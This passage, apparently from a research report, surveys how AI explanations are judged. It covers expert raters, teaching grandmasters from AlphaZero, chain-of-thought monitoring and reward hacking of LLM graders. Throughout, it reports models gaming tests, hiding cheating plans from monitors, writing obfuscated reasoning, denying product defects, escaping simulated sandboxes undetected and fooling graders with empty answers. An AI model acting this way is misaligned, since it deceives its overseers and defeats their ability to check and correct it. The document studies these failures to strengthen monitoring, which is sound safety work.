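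A later review of 60 experiments, with about 13,800 participants, confirmed the effect among laypeople but found it mild. Asking people to compare explanations may help. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that people who saw a good and a bad explanation side by side usually chose the good one, unless only the bad one contained neuroscience. An explainer competing for approval would therefore have an incentive to add neuroscience to a bad explanation.

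In their own online experiment, Väth and colleagues collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people, including 84 with a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. The neuroscience added to explanations again appealed mainly to people with less expertise. But experts were not clearly better than others at telling good explanations from bad. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Some experienced academics gave 2 or 3 to explanations that only repeated the result.

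An earlier study that Väth and colleagues cite is more favorable to experts, who gave good explanations an average rating of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. Participants in all of these studies rated their satisfaction and were not asked to find an error. Experts might do better if they had to state what an explanation adds to the finding it explains.

### The limits of expertise

Experts cost far more than other raters, mainly because careful checking is slow. The contractors in the prover-verifier experiment made 16,000 quick judgments in at most 200 hours. An expert who spent an hour on each judgment would need about nine years of full-time work to make as many, so experts can usually supply only a small share of the judgments used in training.

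Expertise is also narrow, and experts can misjudge its limits. Väth and colleagues cite research on a "curse of expertise", in which people overestimate how well they can explain topics in their own specialty. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may also overestimate how deeply they understand their explanations. A cardiologist who reviews an AI's advice on a heart patient with kidney disease may not notice that the decisive step falls outside cardiology.

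Experts also fill in missing steps. If a proof includes the line "by the usual argument, the limit exists", a mathematician who has made that argument hundreds of times may supply it automatically and miss the unusual case where it fails. An explainer trained on experts' approval could learn to leave out such steps, because experts find the shorter explanation no less convincing. A less experienced reader might ask how the step works.

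On some tasks the explainer knows more than any available expert. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that raters who can't follow an answer may give it a low score even if it is correct and insightful. Training would then push the model back towards ideas its raters already hold.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

Experts can still be useful on such tasks if the test is whether they learn something. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. They searched its internal representations for ideas behind its plans and kept an idea only if it contained something absent from human games and another AI could learn it from examples.

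Four of the world's best players then took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The study had three stages:

1. Each player chose moves in four positions for each of three or four ideas.
2. The players saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations, but no explanation in words.
3. They chose moves in new positions that involved the same ideas.

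The scores below count a move as right if it matches AlphaZero's. The numbers of positions follow from the reported percentages.

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the players went from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24. In one of the first positions, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where a person would have moved it directly. The pawn move left a weakness that mattered many moves later. The player who missed this idea called it clever after seeing the calculations. That player at first found none of AlphaZero's four moves for the idea, but found two of four in the new positions.

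Another player's case shows why approval is a poor substitute for such a test. After studying AlphaZero's plan in a position where it was a pawn behind, the player commented, "Seems convincing to me." But in a new position based on the same idea, the player considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it. Grandmasters often mentioned the right move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because they trusted more familiar strategies. If AlphaZero had trained on their approval instead of winning games, it might have learned to play more like them.

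The evidence is encouraging but limited. No comparison group took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so practice or easier positions could explain some of the improvement, and the fourth player got only one more answer right. Schut and colleagues also warn that an idea that is easy to teach to an AI may be hard to teach to a person. They chose elite players partly because they can generalize from a few positions, so a casual player given the same material might have learned nothing.

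### One text for two readers

Help that novices need can hinder experts. Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003). In one series of experiments, inexperienced electrical trainees learned most from circuit diagrams with written explanations built into them. After more training, they learned more from the diagrams alone. The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. Novices need the text to supply connections they can't make themselves, but experts have to spend effort matching it to what they already know.

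In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues found that readers who knew little about a topic benefited from a text that spelled out every connection. Knowledgeable readers gained a deeper understanding from a text with gaps, apparently because they had to work out the connections themselves.

A developer who averages scores from laypeople and experts can serve one group badly. Suppose laypeople solve 80% of test problems after reading a detailed text and 50% after a brief one, while experts solve 60% after the detailed text and 85% after the brief one. With equal numbers of each, the detailed text averages 70% and the brief one 67.5%, so training on the average would favour the detailed text. Giving each group the text that suits it would raise the average to 82.5%.

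The explainer could write both the brief and the detailed version from the same solution, as in Kim and Lee's separation of solver and translator. Each version needs its own check, because the brief one may omit a faulty step and the detailed one may add a false statement.

### Readers with different roles

Researchers in explainable AI, which develops ways to explain the outputs of AI systems, have made a related point about people's roles. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six, which a bank's lending model can illustrate:

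- creators, who build the model
- operators, who enter an applicant's details
- executors, who decide on the loan after seeing the model's output
- decision-subjects, who apply for the loan
- data-subjects, whose records the model learned from
- examiners, who audit the model

An explanation that lets the developer of a lending model fix a fault may be useless to a loan applicant. A loan officer can be an expert in lending but a layperson in machine learning, so describing the audience as "expert" tells readers little unless the developer specifies the subject.

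Developers often try explanations on colleagues, who know a lot about AI. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that background matters. People with and without training in AI watched three robots carry supplies across dangerous ground. One robot gave reasons for its moves, another only announced them, and the third displayed numbers from its internal calculations without explaining what they meant.

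Both groups placed unjustified trust in the numbers, but for different reasons. People without AI training tended to take them as a sign of intelligence. People with training thought the numbers could help diagnose the robot's behaviour, even when they couldn't interpret them. A developer's colleagues therefore don't represent the public well, and may need as much testing as anyone else.

### Reasons for the people affected

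Despite these weaknesses, the main argument for a lay audience still holds. Some explanations exist for the people a decision affects. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need to know the rules behind important decisions about them to protect their interests. A person who has lost a benefit, for example, needs to know whether to correct a record, change something or appeal, and can't learn this from an expert's assurance that the system works well.

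European law includes a version of this requirement. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

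The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. A developer can check such an explanation by giving laypeople a prediction test, for instance asking them what the result would have been if the customer's income had been higher.

An intelligible explanation can still be false. A customer can't check it by running the credit model again with a different income, but an auditor with access to the model can. Under the ruling, a company that claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

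## Choosing who reads a model's reasoning for monitoring

An auditor who doubts an explanation can ask to see the working behind it. The closest thing a language model has to a record of that working is its chain of thought, which it writes to reach an answer rather than to convince a reader. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

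A developer must choose a monitor to read the model's reasoning and separately decide whether the monitor's verdict affects training. A monitor that only raises an alarm puts no direct pressure on what the model writes.

### Reading without rewarding

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for keeping the monitor's verdict out of training. The paper's 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They see reasoning in human language as an unusual chance to catch an intention to misbehave, and warn that developers could easily lose it. They accept that monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect how well a model's reasoning can be monitored.

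An invented example shows why rewarding clean reasoning is dangerous. A model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests. It can write an honest program, which passes 30% of the time, or cheat by writing the expected answers into the program, which always passes. The developer then deducts a point whenever the monitor reads the model's reasoning and finds a plan to cheat.

| What the model does | Average reward |
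|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 0 |
| Cheats and leaves the plan out | 1 |

The penalty was supposed to make honest work more rewarding than cheating, but it does so only if the model keeps writing down its plans. Experiments have shown the same effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that training against a monitor of the reasoning can teach a model to keep the bad behaviour and make it harder to see in the text.

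Judging only the final output is safer but doesn't fully protect the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that pressure on the output can spread to the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper offers a remedy for each, and together the remedies improved monitorability and performance compared with ordinary training.

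A developer could instead reward reasoning that leads the monitor to the correct verdict, even when that verdict is that the model is cheating. Anwar and colleagues report that earlier work on this idea found only small and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a yes-or-no verdict gives the model little information about how to improve its reasoning. The developer would also have to know in advance which kinds of misbehaviour to label.

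Verdicts on a model's reasoning can get into training by mistake. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, then investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. An outside reviewer judged in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

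Developers can also end up selecting, more slowly, for models that the monitor does not flag if they change the training each time it raises an alarm and stop when the alarms stop. It is safer to use the monitor's verdict to block an action or call in a person, and to keep at least one monitor out of training decisions.

### Scores for a human reader

A developer who doesn't train on the reasoning still needs to know whether it is getting harder to read. Emmons and colleagues designed their legibility scale for this purpose and paired it with a second score, coverage, which measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that the person who asked the question would need to reach the model's answer. Both scores run from 0 to 4. The instructions to the rater include examples about a right triangle with shorter sides of 3 and 4 and therefore a longest side of 5.

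| Reasoning before the answer "5" | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and works through the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same argument in German, after a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Gives the arithmetic without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Says only that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives the full argument, then rejects it for an invented law | 4 | 4 |

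The last example gets full marks because a monitor could still find the reasoning the answer needed. It takes a separate test to check whether the model's answer follows from its reasoning.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the model hard questions. On an easy question it may not need written reasoning, so the text could be a justification made up afterwards.
2. Keep only the reasoning that led to correct answers. A model that is out of its depth tends to write confused text, which would lower the scores for reasons unrelated to openness.
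3. Have a capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each text using written definitions of the scores.

To check the rater, Emmons and colleagues took a good solution to a chemistry problem and damaged it by hand, either by using flowery or meaningless language or by deleting steps. They refined the instructions until the rater gave the scores they expected, then damaged many other texts automatically. Putting the text into a code or a made-up language cut legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Removing paragraphs lowered coverage but often left legibility intact.

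They applied the scores to five models and repeated the ratings with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in case Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own writing. The table shows the scores as percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility (rated by Pro) | Legibility (rated by Flash) | Coverage (rated by Pro) | Coverage (rated by Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
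| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

These models date from 2025, and the scores reflect how the models write when they have no reason to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues advise against using the scores as a training reward, because a model could learn to raise them without becoming easier to monitor.

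### What a strong rater misses

The definitions refer to a person with the same language and expertise as the user, but the marks come from a model that has far more knowledge than most users. Suppose a chemistry solution jumps from one compound to another without naming the reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro may fill in the reaction without detecting the gap, and give full marks for coverage to a text a student could not follow. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's abilities determine which steps a model can skip without losing marks.

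A person also gets tired while reading. A model that reads thirty pages of clear but repetitive reasoning in seconds might rate them 4, while a person might give up on page five. The checks on the rater don't show how large these differences are, because they relied on crude damage to the reasoning, such as codes and deleted paragraphs, and compared the results with the researchers' expectations instead of with ratings from a group of users.

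In the second set of ratings, Flash rated Qwen3's legibility 3.7 points lower than Pro did and DeepSeek-R1's 1.4 points lower, but rated the Gemini models about the same. This may be because Flash is a weaker reader, in which case a still weaker reader, or a person, might find larger differences. Or both raters may be used to Gemini's style. Flash is from the same family as Pro, so it is a poor check for family bias.

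Emmons and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on monitorability in general, because an AI monitor might understand text that a person can't. The scores are a lower bound only if the rater marks as strictly as a person would. A developer can test this by removing the final answer from a sample of the reasoning, giving the sample to people with the users' level of knowledge, and counting how many reach the answer.

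A strong model is better suited to the role of monitor. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports one researcher's view that AI agents now produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. A sensible division of labor would have a strong model search all of the reasoning for danger and people read a sample to check that they can still follow it. If only the model can follow the reasoning, people can't easily check its verdicts.

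### Text that no audience shapes

When the reward depends only on the final answer, training favours whatever text helps the model reach that answer, whether or not anyone can read it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 models and found that three, DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed meaningless phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to produce less legible reasoning.

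The strange passages may help the model reach its answers. When Jose cut the reasoning off at a threshold of legibility and had the model answer from what was left, accuracy fell by 53%. Part of that drop may come from having less reasoning, but the removed text is hard to dismiss as noise. Jose considers whether the odd words are a hidden code, leftovers with no remaining purpose, or a side effect of training, but does not settle on one explanation. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions, so it may be least useful to a monitor on the questions where the monitor most needs it.

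Jose's description of DeepSeek-R1 is hard to reconcile with the 99.2% legibility score that Emmons and colleagues gave it. They scored only correct answers, which may have excluded much of the worst text, and the two studies used different questions and scales. Gemini 2.5 Pro, their rater, may also have made sense of passages that another reader would call nonsense. A developer who quotes a legibility score should therefore name the rater.

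Schoen and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in its reasoning in ways that don't match their ordinary meanings. Emmons and colleagues imitated this style in one of their tests of the rater. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* also mentions gibberish in GPT-5's reasoning, but concludes that models still mostly reason in a way people can understand when it matters.

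Hard problems force models to write down their reasoning. In *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, Dhoot gave eleven models hints about the answers to questions. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when a hint required calculation, they had to work it out in the text. A monitor therefore has a better chance of catching a plan that takes many steps than a bad decision the model can make without intermediate steps.

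Training a model only on its answers doesn't always make its reasoning harder to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make reasoning more monitorable, even when monitorability isn't rewarded. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning, at the scale OpenAI then used, had not meaningfully reduced monitorability. When training doesn't reward reasoning that a reader can follow, legibility depends on the model, the task and the training method, so developers have to keep measuring it.

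### Summaries for users

Many AI products show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. The summary has to be short, pleasant to read and relevant to the user's question, while the raw text only has to help the model. A second model often writes the summary, and it can turn gibberish into tidy prose, just as Kim and Lee's translator turned rough solutions into checkable ones.

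Suppose the raw reasoning includes "can't fix the bug, so return the expected value for these three inputs". A summary might say that the model "adjusted the function to handle the test cases". This would be clear to a user, but it would leave out the evidence a monitor needs. The summary would also score highly for legibility, though the score would measure the summarizer's writing rather than the model's reasoning.

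Emmons and colleagues scored only internal reasoning, which limited them to models whose raw reasoning they could read. An outside evaluator who receives only summaries can't repeat their test. A developer who wants users to rely on summaries should plant a known problem in samples of raw reasoning and check how often it appears in the summaries.

### Reasoning that stays out of the text

Even an ideal reader can't find a plan that the model never wrote down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, studied two abilities that could deprive monitors of evidence. One is solving problems without a chain of thought. The other is controllability, which *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* measures by telling a model what may or may not appear in its reasoning while it solves a real task.

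| Part of development | Effect that OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text | Better prediction goes with better reasoning without text |
| Architecture, the design of the network | Some changes improve reasoning without text |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the reasoning text |
| Training on text that models wrote | Can increase control over the reasoning text |

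The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, because a model that could hide its reasoning may never do so. They still conclude that monitoring models through their reasoning will become harder as models become more intelligent. Pretraining is the most awkward item in the table for a developer, because improving prediction is also one of the main ways to improve models.

The reinforcement learning result differs from OpenAI's earlier finding that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that more training after pretraining made them worse at it. The newer study reports only that reinforcement learning can increase control, so both results may hold for the models and training methods tested.

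*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), AISI's December study, found that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

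Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

AISI also instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can do, and tested whether a monitor that saw only their actions would catch them. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

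*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. This is a reason to give the monitor the reasoning as well as the actions while the reasoning is still informative. According to Mills, OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was not intentional.

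If a model knows about a monitor, the monitor can also influence its written reasoning, even when the monitor's verdict doesn't affect the reward. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. Developers should therefore compare a model's reasoning with and without a mention of the monitor.

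AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats oversight as increasingly important because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself. Outsiders can follow this decline to some extent. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the paper by Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the EU's code of practice they file this information with the European AI Office.

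### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues propose training for monitorability without a monitor, by rewarding reasoning that is informative about the model's output. They maximize the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. This measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

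To estimate it, they have the model make n attempts at the same prompt, then use a fixed copy of the model to calculate how likely each output would be after the reasoning from every attempt. The reward for attempt i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [log p(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) · Σ_k p(o_i | x, z_k))]

where |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. The first term is high if the output is likely after its own reasoning. The second subtracts how likely it is after the reasoning from an average attempt.

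For example, suppose the model makes four attempts at a question and the first ends in the single token "yes". The copy gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 after the first attempt's reasoning, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all four pieces of reasoning made "yes" equally likely, the reward would be zero, because reading the reasoning would not help predict the answer.

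The most informative quarter of attempts all get the same reward, so training mostly discourages uninformative reasoning. Training also penalizes the model if it starts to produce different outputs from the same reasoning. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving old phrases new private meanings.

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three test models whose reasoning had already become less useful to a monitor:

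| Test model | How the reasoning deteriorated | Before the method | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, science questions | Reward for brevity | Score of 3.48 out of 4 (originally 3.79) | About 3.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | Training to cheat on tests and evade a monitor | Monitor catches 1.4% of cheating | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, customer support | Training on documents about concealment and a monitor | Monitor catches 39.5% of false denials | 93.1% |

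In the first case, a model rated the reasoning for legibility and coverage, using the definitions of Emmons and colleagues. The method recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On other tests, it recovered 42% (general knowledge) and 24% (competition mathematics). Simply rewarding longer reasoning did about as well, so this case is the weakest evidence for the method.

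The programming result is more convincing. A model rewarded for length wrote reasoning just as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. The method also reduced cheating from 86% of programs to 27%, and raised the share of programs that really worked from 11% to 49%. By these figures, undetected cheating fell from about 85 programs in 100 to about 17, though the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

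The customer-support model had learned to deny product defects and to make its reasoning about this harder to follow. It had only read documents describing a monitor and the threat of shutdown, and had neither seen examples of disguised reasoning nor been rewarded for it. After the new training, the share of defects it denied fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of defect cases in which the monitor missed a denial fell from about a third to under 2%.

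Anwar and colleagues separate two kinds of improvement. A model may behave as before but write more openly about it, or it may switch to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour. Most of the gain in working programs came from the second kind. This is welcome when the new behaviour is better, but the reward does not depend on whether the behaviour is good, so a model that cheats openly can receive as much reward as one that is open about doing the task honestly.

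The method also helped with undamaged models. On a set of harmful requests, a small monitor read part of a model's reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be unsafe. Its accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The reasoning became slightly shorter, so extra length can't explain the gain.

### The model as its own audience

No monitor takes part in this training, so the explainer has no particular monitor to learn to evade. But it still has an audience, a fixed copy of itself whose predictions determine the reward. The method is a reproduction test, and the copy may understand things that no other reader does.

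The penalty for new meanings addresses only part of this problem, because it compares the model with its earlier self. It discourages codes the model might invent during training, but not codes it already has. If a model already uses "overshadow" to mean that it will fake a test result, writing "overshadow" helps the copy predict the fake and incurs no penalty, even though a person would learn nothing from the word.

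*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* argues that mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to extract the information and judge it well. Anwar and colleagues target only the mutual information. Their results suggest that the text became more useful to other readers, since the monitors were separate models and did better after training. But those readers were all models, so a developer would still need to test the reasoning on people.

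Reasoning can also predict the output without telling a monitor what it needs to know. Reasoning that lists every line of a program in advance predicts the program perfectly, but may not reveal that one line exists to leak a password. And if a model would give the same output whatever reasoning it wrote, no reasoning can earn much reward, so the method gives the model little incentive to explain a decision it has effectively already made.

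Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown how well the gains hold up after further training, or against a model that actively tries to evade monitoring. A developer who adopts the method should repeat the measurements after each later stage of training, using a monitor that played no part in any of those stages.

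## Testing an audience for exploitation and combining audiences

Because training searches for mistakes the audience accepts, a developer has to test the audience on explanations designed to fool it as well as on ordinary ones. The developer also has to compare the audience's verdicts with those of readers outside the training.

### A procedure in six steps

Suppose a company wants a model to write mathematics solutions for teachers, who will have two minutes to decide whether to give each solution to a class. A small model will stand in for the teachers during training.

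1. Name the audience that finally matters, the decision it will make and the time it will have. Stop if nobody could find out whether a sample of explanations is right, even with unlimited time, because the later steps need known answers.
2. Choose a stand-in that is cheap enough to judge every attempt in training. Stop if every affordable candidate makes mostly the same mistakes as the explainer.
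3. Measure how often the stand-in accepts right and wrong explanations before training. Include empty answers and persuasive nonsense among the wrong ones. Stop if the two rates are close, or if the stand-in passes answers with no content.
4. Train a copy of the explainer to convince the stand-in of wrong answers, as the sneaky prover does in a prover-verifier game, for at least as long as the real training will last. Stop if the stand-in accepts these wrong explanations nearly as often as right ones.
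5. Show the same explanations to an audience that took no part in training. Stop if it accepts them too, because a new stand-in may then have the same weakness. If it rejects them, replace or retrain the stand-in and go back to step 3.
6. Show a random sample to the people the stand-in represents, under realistic conditions. Stop if they accept the attacking explainer's wrong solutions much more often than ordinary wrong ones.

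The company might get these invented results:

| Reader | Ordinary wrong solutions accepted | Attacking explainer's wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | 10% | 60% |
| Outside model | 8% | 15% |
| Teachers | 12% | 35% |

The company should not train against this stand-in. The outside model rejects most of the solutions that fool the stand-in, so many of the tricks are probably specific to the stand-in. But teachers accept more than a third of those solutions, and a company that relied on the outside model alone would have missed this. The company should also repeat steps 5 and 6 on the real explainer at intervals during its training.

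### Empty answers and persuasive wording

Language models that grade answers can pass responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". Its grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these correct even though it had the reference answer.

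On one set of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 73.0% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67.0%, GPT-4o 28.9% and Claude 4 0.5%. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted it 11.7% of the time, so a larger grader isn't always safer. Zhao and colleagues then retrained Qwen2.5-7B as a grader, using training data that included 20,000 added opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. After that, it almost stopped accepting such responses.

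Newer graders still differ widely in how often they accept empty answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of 471 mathematics problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 kinds of empty answer tested on at most 1.5%.

Style can also raise a grader's score. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to flawed solutions without changing their content, and every grader it tested was vulnerable. The persuasive wording could also make a grader prefer the worse of two solutions shown side by side. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to raise its score from a small grader by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. The score rose sharply, but the model's accuracy on school mathematics peaked early.

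### Which weakness training finds

A list of a grader's weaknesses does not tell a developer which one training will exploit. Lyu and colleagues predicted this from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = how often the explainer writes the pattern × how often the audience accepts it

In one comparison, a grader accepted a vague promise of a proof 90% of the time and a boast about "advanced algorithms" only 61% of the time. But the model wrote the boast at least 3.6 times as often and exploited it first. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That was also the pattern the grader accepted most often in only six of those runs.

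A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether models would exploit it. One grader, retrained from another, was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one.

These experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rarely produced the patterns by itself. The researchers had to add the patterns to its training examples, and without them no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The results are therefore better evidence of which weakness a model finds first than of how often models find one.

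A short trial can miss a weakness that a longer one would reveal. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a grader known biases and recorded when a model began to exploit each one. On instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting a bias towards certain words at about training step 116, but a bias towards self-praise only at about step 478. It exploited a bias sooner when good answers already tended to contain the favoured feature.

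The late discovery was still harmful. In a separate run on health questions, training with the self-praise bias lowered the model's score on a health test from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without it raised the score to 47.4.

### When approval rises and quality falls

The main warning sign is that the training audience's approval keeps rising while accuracy, or the approval of an outside audience, falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimized a language model for a smaller model's score.

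The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose with it at first, then levelled off and fell. When the researchers optimized by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model originally wrote. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes the later loss. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the improvement is gone at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the curve is d(α − β log d).

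More preference data improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in the part of people. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. By this rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Allowing K to grow much beyond log M adds no benefit and increases the risk of exploitation.

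The same curve appears when language models grade answers against a list of criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and an outside grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The outside grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the outside grader's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

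Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either grader would shift its curve up or down but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. A growing gap between the two scores is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than a gap at a single moment. The outside grader can still be wrong, particularly if its errors change as the model's style changes.

An outside audience should also be free to judge by criteria other than those used in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a panel of three leading models compared a model trained with a strong grader to its untrained version on medical questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the training criteria, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer, less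 relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and very little penalized errors.

That study also measured exploitation directly. At each check, it took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak grader on medical questions, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong grader. A developer who sees such a rise should stop training and go back to the version of the model that scored best with the outside audience.

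### Requiring two readers to agree

As with juries in a debate, a panel of readers helps less when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose two readers each accept 20% of wrong explanations and 90% of right ones. If their errors are independent, 4% of the wrong explanations will pass both readers (0.2 × 0.2). If the same explanations often fool both, that figure could be 15%. The table compares these cases for 100 right and 100 wrong explanations, assuming that the readers reject right ones independently.

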